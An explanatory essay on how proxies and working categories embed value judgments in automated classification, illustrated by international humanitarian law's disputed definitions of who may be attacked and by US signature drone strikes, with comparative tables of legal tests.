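# How rough working categories carry hidden value judgments into automated classification

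## What a combatant, a proxy and a classifier are

Automated classification is the use of software to sort people or things into categories. Banks use it to sort loan applicants, welfare offices to sort claims, and armed forces to sort people under surveillance. The institution usually starts from a concept that is disputed and cannot be measured directly, such as creditworthiness, need or membership of an enemy force. It therefore uses a proxy, which is something it can record in place of the concept, such as an income, an age or a phone call. The simplified class into which it then sorts people, such as "operative" or "affiliate", is its working category.

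The practice is much older than computers. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook (Hardt and Recht, 2021), describes how the astronomer Edmund Halley estimated in 1693 what share of a population could bear arms. Using a table of how many people of each age lived in the city of Breslau, he added up everyone between 18 and 56, halved the total to count only the men, and arrived at 26%. That estimate is good enough for a king raising an army. But if an enemy used the same figure to decide whom to shoot at, the arithmetic would still be correct, and the enemy would be treating a quarter of the city as soldiers.

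### Combatants and civilians

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, forbids an army from treating a city that way. Its central rule, the principle of distinction, is that the parties "shall at all times distinguish between the civilian population and combatants". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have entrusted with promoting understanding of IHL, quotes this wording in *Practice Relating to Rule 1*, citing Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

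A person's legal rights and protections in war depend on whether he is a combatant or a civilian. A combatant has the right to fight. The enemy may attack him, but may not punish him after capture merely for having fought. A civilian has no such right and may face prosecution for fighting, but nobody may attack him except while he takes a direct part in hostilities. States have disagreed about how to define combatants. According to the ICRC's online casebook, powerful and well-equipped states wanted combatants to be strictly defined and clearly identified. Weaker states wanted to be able to draw on extra people and keep fighting under occupation, which is nearly impossible if fighters must identify themselves at all times.

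The law recognises two types of armed conflict, and the word "combatant" applies to only one of them. An international armed conflict is a resort to armed force between states, however short. A non-international armed conflict is fought between a government and an organised armed group (the fighting force of a non-state party), or between such groups. The ICRC's *How is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024) says that for the second type the group must be organised and the violence intense enough, conditions that go back to a 1995 decision of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Judges treat a command structure, a headquarters or control of territory as signs of organisation, and the number of clashes, the weapons used and the number of casualties as signs of intensity. No single sign is necessary. No central authority classifies conflicts,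 so the parties have to classify their own. In 2024 legal advisers at the ICRC put the number of armed conflicts at over 120. Most were non-international, and the number of that type had tripled since the turn of the millennium.

In a war between states, membership of the armed forces is largely a formal matter. Additional Protocol I defines a party's armed forces as all organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to that party. Domestic law determines who belongs to a regular army, and uniforms and insignia show it. The enemy may attack soldiers almost regardless of what they do, including an army truck driver who has never fired a shot. Older treaties set further conditions for militia members to qualify for prisoner-of-war status, including a distinctive sign recognisable at a distance and weapons carried openly.

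No equivalent definition exists for civil wars and insurgencies, mainly for political reasons. A definition of "combatant" would carry the combatant's right to fight, and, according to the ICRC's casebook, states do not want to give anyone a right to fight government forces. The customary rules that define combatants therefore apply only in international armed conflict, as *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* notes, although IHL also binds armed groups in civil wars and insurgencies. Soldiers in those wars still have to tell fighters from civilians, and they will spare people who look like civilians only if they can expect such people not to attack them.

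The treaties use the terms "civilian", "armed forces" and "organised armed group" for non-international conflicts but define none of them. A draft article of the second Additional Protocol, which covers such conflicts, described a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and any organised armed group, but the negotiators dropped it in a last-minute effort to simplify the text. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which is not legally binding, defines a member of an armed group as someone with a "continuous combat function", roughly a lasting role in the fighting itself. People who only accompany or support the group remain civilians. This test is hard to apply from a distance because armed groups rarely enrol anyone formally, many of their fighters wear no uniform, and a person's tie to the group may come from conviction, forced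 recruitment or family. An army that wants to sort thousands of people in such a conflict therefore has to create its own working category.

### A driver, stage by stage

A hypothetical man owns a minibus in a district that an armed group partly controls. Most days he drives traders to market. About twice a month, fighters phone him and have him drive them at night to a village near the front. They pay the fare. He has never held a weapon and is not sure what would happen if he refused. The government's army has data on him and is building a classifier, a program that assigns people to categories, to find members of the group.

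The army first has to choose a construct, a concept it wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this vocabulary from the social sciences to software. They point out that even measuring a person's height requires decisions, such as whether shoes count and whether standing height matters for someone who uses a wheelchair. Defining "member of the armed group" requires harder decisions. If membership means having a role in the fighting, the driver is probably outside it. If it means being useful to the fighters, he is inside. Unless someone in the army chooses a meaning, one will be set by default in the later stages.

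The analysts next choose the target variable, the quantity that the model will predict. It has to appear in records, and "member" does not. They might choose "took part in an attack", "was detained as a member" or "travelled repeatedly with known fighters". For the driver, the answers could well be no, not yet and yes. Employers face the same problem in milder form. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of a firm that wants to hire "good" sales staff. The firm might care about how personable applicants are, but sales figures are easier to monitor, so it defines a good employee as one with high predicted sales. Barocas and Selbst, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that there are usually many ways to define "good", and that reasonable people will disagree about them.

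Suppose the army chooses repeated travel with fighters as its target variable. A model needs many labels, each giving the value of that variable for one past case, so an analyst marks several thousand old files yes or no. Somebody must tell the analyst how many trips count as "repeatedly", and whether a man who drove under threat counts. The software cannot revise those answers, and it takes its training examples as ground truth, as Barocas and Selbst put it in their testimony.

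The features are the facts about each person that the model uses to make its prediction. The army has phone records, vehicle sightings, age and sex. It has no record of fares or threats, so the model can't use the details that would most help the driver. Barocas and Selbst call this a problem of granularity, because data detailed enough to classify most people correctly may be too coarse for a minority. Designers also decide which of the available facts to leave out. The testimony describes a company called Evolv, whose software estimated how soon employees would quit. Distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but Evolv removed it because distance can correlate with race in segregated cities. Whether to give up some predictive power for fairness was a value judgment that statistics could not settle.

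From the features the model computes a score. An early design shows how. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, which Hardt and Recht describe, read an image of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 light sensors, multiplied each pixel by a coefficient and added up the results. A positive total put the image in one class, and any other total put it in the second. Whenever the machine got a training example wrong, it adjusted the coefficients. Imagine that the army's model, after the same kind of training, ends up with this formula:

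score = (night trips to the front in a month) + 2 × (fighters' phones in the call record)

The driver made two trips, and two of his passengers had phoned him to arrange them, so he scores 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. The score measures how closely his data resemble the files the analyst marked yes, not how dangerous he is. Even the training method can contain a judgment. The Perceptron's training rule made corrections in the same way after every mistake, so using it on people treats a wrongly accused driver and an overlooked fighter as equally bad.

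A score puts people in a category only after someone sets a cut-off, the value above which a person counts as a member. The minibus driver counts as an "operative" with a cut-off of 5 but not with a cut-off of 7. Analysts can use the data to count how many people fall on either side of each value, but not to determine how many drivers the army should be willing to misclassify to miss one fewer fighter.

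In the last step, the army acts on its list. It might use the list to choose whom to question at a checkpoint, detain or kill, and an air strike requires more certainty than a roadside question. Often the program is a decision-support system, which proposes names for an officer who formally decides. If the screen shows the officer the word "operative" and the number 6, the officer doesn't see the decisions that the analysts already made about trips, threats and phones.

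### Value judgments and ordinary errors

Some of what can go wrong for the driver is plain error. If he bought his phone second-hand, his call record may include fighters whom only the previous owner rang. The record is then false by the army's own standard, and better information would correct it. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar error that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, twice their actual wage, and lose benefit as a result.

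For a simple measurement like height, Jacobs and Wallach write the error as an equation:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

The n-th reading ĥₙ equals the true height h plus an error εₙ. If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many readings approaches h. If the errors lean one way, the average stays off however many readings are taken. On dating websites, for example, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, and averaging more profiles does not remove the overstatement. Careful work can find and reduce both kinds of error, but more readings cannot settle whether to include shoes, because that depends on how h is defined.

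A hidden value judgment is a choice about who matters, or about which error is worse, that people present as a technical or factual matter. One can tell it from an ordinary error by asking whether perfect data would end the disagreement. Suppose an army uses a model to identify members of an armed group among 1,000 people. Forty of them fight, and another sixty have driven, fed or housed fighters but have never fought. If the model's target variable is "assists the group", and fighting counts as assisting, the labels mark 100 people. A flawless model flags exactly those 100, and the army can truthfully report an accuracy of 100%. A lawyer who agrees with the army on every fact about every person, but holds that only those who fight are members, will count sixty false positives, people wrongly placed in the category.

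Testing the model will not reveal the dispute. Developers usually check a model against cases held back from training, but the same process labelled those cases. Passi and Barocas write that such a test measures the ability "to predict the label, not the true outcome". Their example is arrest, a common proxy for crime. Police arrest some groups out of proportion to the crimes those groups commit, and a model can predict arrests very well while reproducing that bias.

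The line between an error and a value judgment is not always clear. An institution that learns of an error and leaves it uncorrected because the people it affects are few or cannot complain has made a choice about who matters. Some value judgments are made openly. The ICRC published its membership test with its reasons, and said that the test was its own view and that the experts it consulted had not all agreed. People who think the test is too narrow can therefore respond to its reasons.

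The idea that categories carry judgments of this kind predates machine learning on personal data. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Bowker and Star studied classification systems such as the international list of causes of death and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They wrote that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another." They considered this inescapable and not bad in itself, but dangerous because it is an ethical choice. In one of their examples, the US immigration service classed some races and social classes as desirable residents, which produced quotas that favoured affluent people from northern and western Europe. They also observed that people rarely notice a classification until it breaks down or someone disputes it.

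In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) raised a similar concern about data mining and American employment law. They argued that discrimination by software is almost always an unintended result of how people use it, which makes its source hard to find and to explain to a court. In testimony the year before, they had put the definition of the problem first among the possible sources, since each way of defining a "good" employee can disadvantage legally protected groups to a greater or lesser degree.

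How such definitions come about in practice is less well documented. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team and followed a project on car loans. The team kept renegotiating what it was trying to predict, partly based on the data it had, and rarely discussed the ethics of the options. This was one company with a commercial aim, and an army or a welfare office may work differently. Barocas also sees an opportunity in this process, and argued in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019) that turning a goal into a formal problem can make explicit the beliefs and values behind a project. An officer who judges drivers by instinct may never have to say what counts as membership. The army's analysts had to write down "travelled repeatedly with known fighters", and a lawyer who gets to read that line can dispute it.

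## Defining who may be attacked: the ICRC guidance and its rivals

Civilians lose their protection from attack "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Both 1977 Additional Protocols contain this rule, but no treaty defines direct participation, and states have tended to decide case by case. Schmitt (2010), in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities*, wrote that the analysis verged on "know it when you see it". The lack of a definition became a bigger problem as more civilians moved in and out of the fighting. By September 2009 the US command responsible for Iraq and Afghanistan had 242,230 civilians under contract, some of them armed guards. Its opponents often farmed by day and fought by night.

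In 2003 the ICRC and the T.M.C. Asser Institute in The Hague set out to clarify the term. They held five meetings up to 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts from universities, armed forces, governments and non-governmental organisations, all taking part in a private capacity. The organisers wanted a consensus document but did not get one. Schmitt, who wrote one of the papers the experts discussed, reported in a second article that a significant number of participants, including him, asked the ICRC to delete their names after reading the final draft. They were concerned that readers would take them for supporters. In 2009 the ICRC published the Interpretive Guidance without naming any participants.

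The guidance therefore represents the views of the ICRC alone. It is not binding, because only states can make binding law, either by treaty or through practice they follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Van der Toorn, in *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, thought the guidance might well influence courts and the rules states give their soldiers, but Schmitt doubted that states at war would use it at all.

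### What counts as a direct part

Under the guidance, an act is direct participation only if it meets three conditions together: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely either to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. Military damage can be slight and need not involve a weapon. Tapping the phones of the enemy's high command is enough, and so is clearing mines the enemy has laid. Refusing to act as an informant is not enough, because failing to help an army does not harm it. Cutting off a town's water is also not enough, unless it affects military operations.

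The requirement of direct causation excludes most of the work that keeps a war going. The act must bring about the harm "in one causal step", or form an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. An unbroken chain of events is not sufficient, so assembling a roadside bomb in a workshop is not direct participation, although planting it is. It also does not matter whether the fighters could have managed without the help. Supplying their food is indirect participation even though they cannot fight without it, while acting as one of several lookouts at an ambush is direct participation even if the others would have been enough. The ICRC included the clause about coordinated operations because modern attacks divide up the work. In a drone strike, one person flies the aircraft, another marks the target and a third transmits the orders. All of them participate directly, even though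 few of them cause the harm on their own.

Belligerent nexus means the act must be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Bank robbers who shoot at police do not meet this condition, nor do refugees who block a road an army needs or villagers who use force against soldiers who have come to loot. The purpose of the act matters, not the state of mind of the person doing it, so a civilian who acts under threat can lose protection, and so can a child. The guidance makes exceptions for people who do not know their role, such as a driver unaware of the bomb in his vehicle, and for people under physical coercion.

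Whether the minibus driver who carries fighters at night meets these conditions depends on the trip. The ICRC counts transporting personnel as direct participation if the transporter does it for "the execution of a specific hostile act". The driver is taking a direct part if his passengers are on their way to attack an outpost that night, even if he was too frightened to refuse, but not if they are returning to their quarters with no particular attack planned. The army's phone records and vehicle sightings would look the same in both cases.

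One of the sharper disagreements was over when voluntary human shields lose their protection from attack. The experts discussed a woman who hid two fighters behind her robe while they shot at their enemy. The ICRC would say that she took a direct part in hostilities because she was a physical obstacle. Civilians who gather around a building to deter an air strike usually obstruct nothing, since the bomb can destroy the building anyway. They only make the strike harder to justify legally, so they keep their protection. Schmitt has criticised this distinction, and Nils Melzer, the ICRC legal adviser who wrote the guidance, has defended it.

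### The revolving door

A civilian who joins a raid on Monday and goes back to farming on Tuesday has full protection again on Tuesday. Participation includes travelling to and from the raid, and ends when he has, for example, hidden the weapon and taken up something else. If he joins another raid on Friday, he loses protection again. Lawyers call this the "revolving door". Between raids, soldiers may use force against him only as police would, or in self-defence.

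The ICRC calls the revolving door "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. It reasons that past raids do not reliably predict future ones, especially when someone joined under pressure. Soldiers looking at a man in a field cannot tell how often he has fought or whether he intends to fight again, and if they could attack him for his presumed intentions, they would kill civilians by mistake. Not all the experts accepted this. The ICRC (2008) report on that year's meeting records arguments for and against continuous loss of protection for civilians who participate persistently.

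The revolving door does not apply to members of an organised armed group. Someone with a continuous combat function ceases to be a civilian, and the enemy may attack him at any time, even while he is sleeping or eating, until he gives up the role. The role can consist of preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts, and it can begin before the first one, once the group has recruited, trained and equipped him to fight. Someone who trains and then returns to civilian life is, like a reservist, a civilian until the group calls him back. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists stay civilians however long they serve, and so do people who buy, smuggle, make or maintain weapons outside specific operations.

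The ICRC justified the harsher treatment of members by comparing the two sides. A government soldier may be attacked at any time. If a full-time insurgent regained protection every evening, his side would have a large advantage, and the government's army might stop respecting the law altogether. The guidance therefore also includes equality between the parties, but the ICRC extends it only to people who fight.

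Even against someone who has lost protection, the ninth section of the ICRC guidance limits force to what is "actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose" in the circumstances. In one of its examples, a civilian in a restaurant uses a mobile phone to pass targeting information to an attacking air force, which counts as direct participation. But if the other side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest the caller at no extra risk, and then they should not kill him. On a conventional battlefield, the limit would rarely change how much force soldiers may use.

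This section divided the experts more than any other question of method. One group held that soldiers may kill an enemy only if they cannot capture him, and another that the law of war contains no duty to capture. But nobody claimed that soldiers must take additional risks to spare an enemy, or that they may kill when there is plainly no need. Schmitt objected that the ICRC did not have to address the subject in order to define direct participation. W. Hays Parks, another participant, described the section in the title of an article as the product of "No Mandate, No Expertise" and as "Legally Incorrect". Schmitt's *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law* gives the legal argument against the section, which is that states have already balanced necessity against humanity in each existing rule, so nobody can use the two principles again as an extra rule. The ICRC answers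 that the absence of protection from attack is not the same as a right to kill "without further considerations".

### Equality between armies

An army cook is a combatant, but under the guidance a cook who works full time for an insurgent group is a civilian. The critics regard this as unfair to states, and most of their other objections stem from it.

Schmitt says that the experts had agreed on a compromise. Those who wanted to protect as many people as possible accepted that an organised armed group is equivalent to an army, so its members could be attacked at any time. The combat function test then returned much of the group to civilian status. Schmitt rejects the test and regards membership as sufficient. Several experts supported an alternative that would have had the same result. Members would remain civilians, but they would count as participating directly in hostilities, and so could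 be attacked, for as long as they belonged to the group. A member who wanted protection would have to leave, and he would bear the risk that soldiers failed to notice he had left, since the law never envisaged his fighting.

Three other participants published criticisms alongside Schmitt's. Kenneth Watkin wanted membership to cover support roles such as supply, as it does in a state's forces. Bill Boothby criticized the ICRC's account of when participation begins and ends. Parks, besides opposing the limits on force, insisted that the enemy may attack a combatant "at any time, wherever located", whatever his duties.

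Schmitt also disputes which groups count as part of the armed forces. In a war between states, the ICRC counts an armed group only if it belongs to one of those states, at least by tacit agreement. Under this test, members of an independent group that attacks an invading army are civilians, unless the violence is serious enough to amount to a separate conflict. Schmitt replies that the test comes from the rules on prisoners of war, where it makes sense for states to look after those who fight for them. He thinks targeting should depend on whom the group is fighting against.

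Melzer's main reply to the complaint about cooks is that critics should have compared the insurgent cook with a civilian contractor. As Maddocks explains, the guidance treats such people like the contractors who accompany an army but are neither trained nor expected to fight. States use these contractors to feed and supply their troops and expect the enemy not to target them. Schmitt's own figures strengthen the reply, since 58% of the contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan, about 140,000 people, supported US bases. A government can take its cooks out of the attackable category by signing a contract with a catering company. An insurgent group has no comparable formality, so under the membership approach its cook remains attackable however little he has to do with fighting.

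The reply depends on who the cooks are, which varies from group to group. Some insurgent cooks have had weapons training and will defend the camp if it is attacked, which makes them much like an army cook. Others are local women whom the fighters pay or order to make meals. Melzer thinks that soldiers usually cannot tell these cases apart, and he warns against membership criteria "prone to error, arbitrariness or abuse", such as family ties or abstract affiliation. When soldiers are in doubt, the ICRC says they should presume that a person is a civilian. Schmitt accepts that some mistakes will happen but places more of the risk on the people who chose to join. Better intelligence would reduce the number of mistakes, but Melzer and Schmitt would still disagree about the cook.

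### The US manual and the Israeli court

The US Department of Defense published its position in its Law of War Manual in June 2015. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) compares the manual's December 2016 edition with the ICRC guidance. Under the manual, a civilian can lose protection by making an effective and substantial contribution to the enemy's ability "to conduct or sustain combat operations". The manual is also broader on membership in armed groups. Maddocks quotes its reference to tasks like those of "a combat, combat support, or combat service support role" in a state's forces. Combat service support covers work such as cooking, transport, repairs and pay. The department's lawyers also reject the view that civilians who participate repeatedly regain protection between acts.

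Krebsbach, a US Marine Corps lawyer writing in a personal capacity, supports this direction. He thinks the ICRC rewards unlawful fighting by letting people do a soldier's job for an armed group without a soldier's risk. He proposes looking at "a totality of the circumstances". Commanders would use everything they know about a person to decide whether he performs, formally or continuously, functions that members of a state's armed forces would ordinarily perform.

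This comparison excludes fewer people than it seems to. Large armies employ accountants, broadcasters, police officers and recruiters in uniform, so almost any steady job in an armed group has a military counterpart. Krebsbach himself asks what "sustain" means and how broadly it can be read. The manual lets an army target people, especially bomb-makers, who are indispensable to an insurgency but whom the ICRC guidance protects. But it also allows two careful commanders with the same file to reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule.

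The Israeli Supreme Court had taken a different approach in December 2006, when it ruled on a challenge by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel to the government's policy of targeted killings. The judges held that members of independent Palestinian armed groups were civilians and, as Schmitt notes, rejected the government's argument that the words "for such time" were not part of customary law. But they read those words broadly. In a passage that the ICRC quotes, they wrote that a civilian who joins a terrorist organisation that becomes his "home", and commits "a chain of hostilities, with short periods of rest between them", loses immunity for the whole chain, because each rest is "nothing other than preparation for the next hostility".

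For an active attacker, this comes close to the membership approach, although the court kept calling him a civilian. It is much narrower for his supporters. The judges counted driving ammunition to the place where fighters will use it and sending someone to carry out an attack as direct participation. They counted selling food, giving money and spreading propaganda as indirect. They also held that soldiers may not attack even a direct participant "if a less harmful means can be employed", such as arrest and trial, unless it would put the soldiers' lives at too great a risk. Melzer cited that holding to support his section on restraint. He did not adopt the reasoning about chains, because he thinks that between attacks soldiers cannot know what a person intends.

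### The case for crude rules

The rule for regular armies is deliberately crude. According to the US manual, soldiers remain lawful targets while they queue for a meal, play sport or sleep. The enemy does not have to show that a particular cook or clerk is dangerous, and may lawfully kill the many who are not.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why people might want rules like this. A restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy customers. The ban keeps out a well-behaved dog and does nothing about a screaming child, so it is both too broad and too narrow for its purpose. If the owner instead told the staff to exclude whatever is annoying, the outcome would depend on their judgment, and they may be hurried, biased or bad at it. A general rule accepts some wrong results in return for taking that judgment away.

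In war, the people judging who may be attacked are frightened, armed and have an interest in the answer, so there is a strong argument for restraining them. The uniform rule protects civilians because it ignores how dangerous they are. A weapons scientist may threaten an army far more than a thousand army cooks do, but under this rule the scientist is a civilian and the cooks are not. If soldiers could attack people in proportion to the threat they posed, weapons scientists would be among the first targets, followed by munitions workers. Some of the ICRC's experts, however, doubted that protection could hold in extreme cases, such as the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War.

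Soldiers also need rules they can apply. Huston (2018), who advised commanders on targeting, described a short sequence of questions that starts from the position that nobody is subject to attack. The adviser first asks whether the person is a member of the armed forces, which is usually quick to answer, and then whether he is a member of an organised armed group. Françoise Hampson, who taught the law of armed conflict for thirty years, warned in 2008 against interpreting the law so strictly that nobody could fight lawfully. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* (2025) recounts that she thought fighting would go on regardless.

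Schauer's argument works less well where the enemy wears no uniform. An army that puts its cook in uniform has already classified him, and the attacker can see the result. In an insurgency, the attacker has to infer who is a member from phone calls, journeys and informants. The rule "soldiers may attack members" is still simple, but applying it takes all the judgment it was supposed to remove, because the people whom Schauer would want to restrain now decide what "member" means.

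The ICRC's test has the same weakness, because a lasting combat role is no more visible than membership. Soldiers need to know a good deal about someone's life to establish that the person has such a role. The experts noted that troops responding to an attack often lack that knowledge and have to go by what people are doing at the time. Attacks on people at rest require solid intelligence about their function.

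A rule that met Schauer's standard in an insurgency would be narrower than any of the rivals. It would let soldiers attack only people they can see carrying out a hostile act. Soldiers could apply this rule, and outsiders could check whether they had followed it. It would also protect every commander who stayed indoors and every fighter between raids, so no army at war is likely to accept it. But it shows that the case for crude rules supports categories based on what people can see, and gives no particular support to broad ones.

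### Eight people under four definitions

Suppose an armed group is fighting its government and runs a small town. Nobody in the group wears a uniform. The army knows exactly what each of the following people does, and is deciding whom it may attack on a night when they are all asleep at home.

- The bomb-maker assembles roadside bombs full time in the group's workshop, without knowing where anyone will use them.
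- The bomb-transporter drives finished bombs every week to the team that plants them the same night.
- The cook makes meals at the fighters' camp and takes orders from its commander.
- The financier collects money for the group from its political office.
- The propagandist works in the same office and makes videos.
- The recruiter finds new fighters for the camp commander, though never for a particular attack.
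- The police officer carries a gun, deals with thefts in the town and answers to the group's civilian administrator.
- The part-time fighter is a farmer who has joined four raids this year and takes no orders between them.

The table applies each definition to these facts. "Disputed" means that lawyers who accept the definition could reasonably disagree.

| Person | ICRC guidance | Membership approach | US manual | Israeli judgment |
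|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-maker | No, but experts split | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Bomb-transporter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cook | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Financier | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Propagandist | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Recruiter | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Police officer | No | No | Disputed | No |
| Part-time fighter | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| **Open to attack** | **1 or 2** | **4 to 7** | **5 to 8** | **1 to 4** |

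The army could lawfully attack one of these people or all eight, depending on the definition, even though the facts about them are the same. These answers concern only status, and the ICRC and the Israeli court would still ask whether soldiers could arrest the person instead.

The bomb-maker is the hardest case for the ICRC. Its guidance places assembling a bomb in a workshop outside direct participation, by analogy with work in an ammunition factory. The experts agreed that factory workers should be protected from attack, but they disagreed about people who make bombs at home, because a small workshop can be so close to the attacks it supplies that making the bomb is part of preparing them. It is hard to explain to soldiers facing these bombs why they may attack the person who plants one but not the person who made it. The ICRC accepts this difficulty because a looser causal test would also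 count the people who sell the wire and the fuel as direct participants.

The financier and the propagandist are disputed cases because many groups have a political side as well as a military one. The ICRC counts only the armed wing as the organised armed group. Schmitt (2020) treats "mixed groups" as a separate problem, and distinguishes who is a member from which members an enemy may target. His earlier article mentions that in 2009 NATO governments were arguing over a policy of attacking Afghan drug lords whose money helped to fund the Taliban. On the ICRC's definition, providing money is indirect participation, whatever the amount. A definition that includes the word "sustain" might cover a large enough sum.

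The police officer exercises authority over a town, which under the ICRC guidance lacks the belligerent nexus. It would be different if the group used its police as fighters. Under the US manual the case is open, because the officer's job resembles that of an army's military police. The part-time fighter's status depends on his record of four raids under the US approach, and on what he is doing tonight under the ICRC's. An Israeli judge would have to decide whether four raids in a year make a chain.

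Only the bomb-transporter may be attacked under all four definitions, and even that depends on where the bombs are going. If the weekly drive ended at a storehouse, with no particular attack planned, the ICRC would class it as general preparation and the driver as a civilian. From the air, that drive could look identical to one delivering bombs for a specific attack until the last turn.

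## Judging by behaviour: signature strikes

A drone crew watching the bomb-transporter's drive would probably not know who was at the wheel, and in a signature strike they would not need to. The attacker fires at unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern, or "signature", that officials link to fighters. A personality strike targets a particular person whom officials have chosen in advance. In April 2013 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller said that signature strikes made up the overwhelming majority of US drone attacks, according to the UCLA International Institute (2013).

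### From a pattern of life to a missile

A personality strike starts with officials reviewing a file on a particular person. *Drone Strikes* (Groves, 2013), a defence of the US programme written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pieces the procedure together from press reports. Officials from several agencies met regularly to discuss the biographies of people proposed for a target list, and might argue over one name for several meetings. They considered how imminent a threat the person posed and whether anyone could capture him. President Obama approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia and the riskier ones in Pakistan. Officials had already decided that the man belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group before a drone crew began looking for him. The crew only had to find him and confirm his identity.

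In a signature strike, analysts have no such file and judge people by their behaviour. They watch people, vehicles or a building on camera, often for days, and build up a "pattern of life", a record of where the people go, whom they meet and what they carry. They may add intercepted calls or reports from informants. They then compare the pattern with a list of signs that officials associate with fighters. If it matches, and the risk to other people looks low enough, the crew may fire. The match takes the place of a separate finding that these people are members of an armed group or are taking a direct part in hostilities.

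The Obama administration did not publish its list. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected the signs that officials, most of them anonymous, had described to journalists. Some were acts, such as assembling a car bomb, and some were places, such as a training camp. One official passed on a joke that the CIA took "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a training camp. Other signs concerned people's company or appearance: consorting with known militants, gathering in large armed groups, or getting into pickup trucks with weapons and heading for the Afghan border.

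*Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* (Common Dreams, 2013) quotes an interview in which Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the broadest version. Asked who could be hit, he said "the definition is a male between the ages of 20 and 40". This is the group Halley counted as able to bear arms, with a narrower age range. Munter did not seem to endorse the definition, adding that one man's combatant is another man's "chump who went to a meeting".

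Personality strikes can depend on signs too. In September 2010, aircraft bombed a convoy in the Afghan province of Takhar to kill Muhammad Amin, a Taliban official. They killed Zabet Amanullah, who was working for a parliamentary candidate, and nine other campaign workers. Officials had a name and a file, but they used a phone as a proxy for the person. Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* (2012) draws on an investigation by Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, who concluded that special forces had relied too heavily on phone data. "We were not tracking the names," one source told her, "we were targeting the telephones." The NATO-led force still insisted that it had killed the right man.

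### From Vietnam to Yemen

American crews were judging strangers from the air long before they had drones. Colin Powell, who later became secretary of state, recalled in his memoirs that soldiers in Vietnam used the abbreviation MAM, for "military-age male". If a helicopter crew saw a peasant who looked suspicious, the pilot fired in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took it as evidence of hostile intent and fired at him. A reader quoted the passage in a comment on *Signature Strikes*, Heller's post on the legal blog Opinio Juris. Powell partly defended the practice, noting that an officer he had served with was killed by sniper fire while observing such men. But the test can hardly have separated fighters from farmers, since anyone might run from gunfire.

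The modern practice dates from early 2008, when President George W. Bush relaxed the rules for Pakistan's tribal areas. Until then, US forces had to confirm a suspected leader's identity before attacking. Now they could strike, for example, a convoy that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if the risk to civilians seemed low. Obama reportedly said "That's not good enough for me" when a CIA official told him about strikes on men whose names the agency did not know. But he allowed the strikes to continue, and in April 2012 he authorised them in Yemen as well. Officials told reporters that the rules there were stricter and required signs of an al-Qaeda leader or a plot against Americans, but outside experts thought some strikes had hit local militants.

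In 2013 Obama issued rules for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of U.S. Targeted Killing* (Blank, 2023) lists the conditions: near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt, no feasible way to capture him, and no reasonable alternative. The target had to be a senior leader or part of a force engaged in hostilities. The rules did not end signature strikes. *Unmasking the ‘Admixture’ War Paradigm* (Choo) quotes an official who told the *Guardian* in 2016 that the United States reserved the right to act "not just against individual terrorist targets".

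Reuters reported in 2010 that drones had killed about 500 militants since 2008, of whom 8%, or about 40, were leaders or organisers whose names the United States could have known beforehand. In 2011 an official said that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. This counts in favour of signature strikes, but it doesn't show how many of the other 460 people fought for anyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* notes that the administration reportedly counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, so official counts are a poor guide to how many of the dead were fighters.

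### Heller's verdicts

When Heller began his study, legal scholars had written almost nothing on signature strikes. In *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, Heller (2013) judged them sign by sign. In his lecture on the article, he said that there were 14 or more reported signs, and that for each one an attacker must be able to say both that the behaviour it describes makes a person a lawful target and that there is enough evidence the person is doing it.

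The table gives the verdicts he discussed in the lecture. The last column applies the ICRC's criteria to show what an attacker still does not know after seeing only the sign.

| Reported sign | Heller's verdict | What the attacker still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Lawful | Whether the weapons are for a particular attack |
| Known al-Qaeda compound | Lawful while in military use | Who is inside |
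| Facilitating terrorist activity | Depends on the kind of help | Whether the help causes harm directly |
| Military-age males in an area of known terrorist activity | Unlawful | Whether they have done anything at all |
| Consorting with known militants | Unlawful | Whether they have any role in the fighting |
| Armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls | Unlawful | Which side they are on and where they are going |

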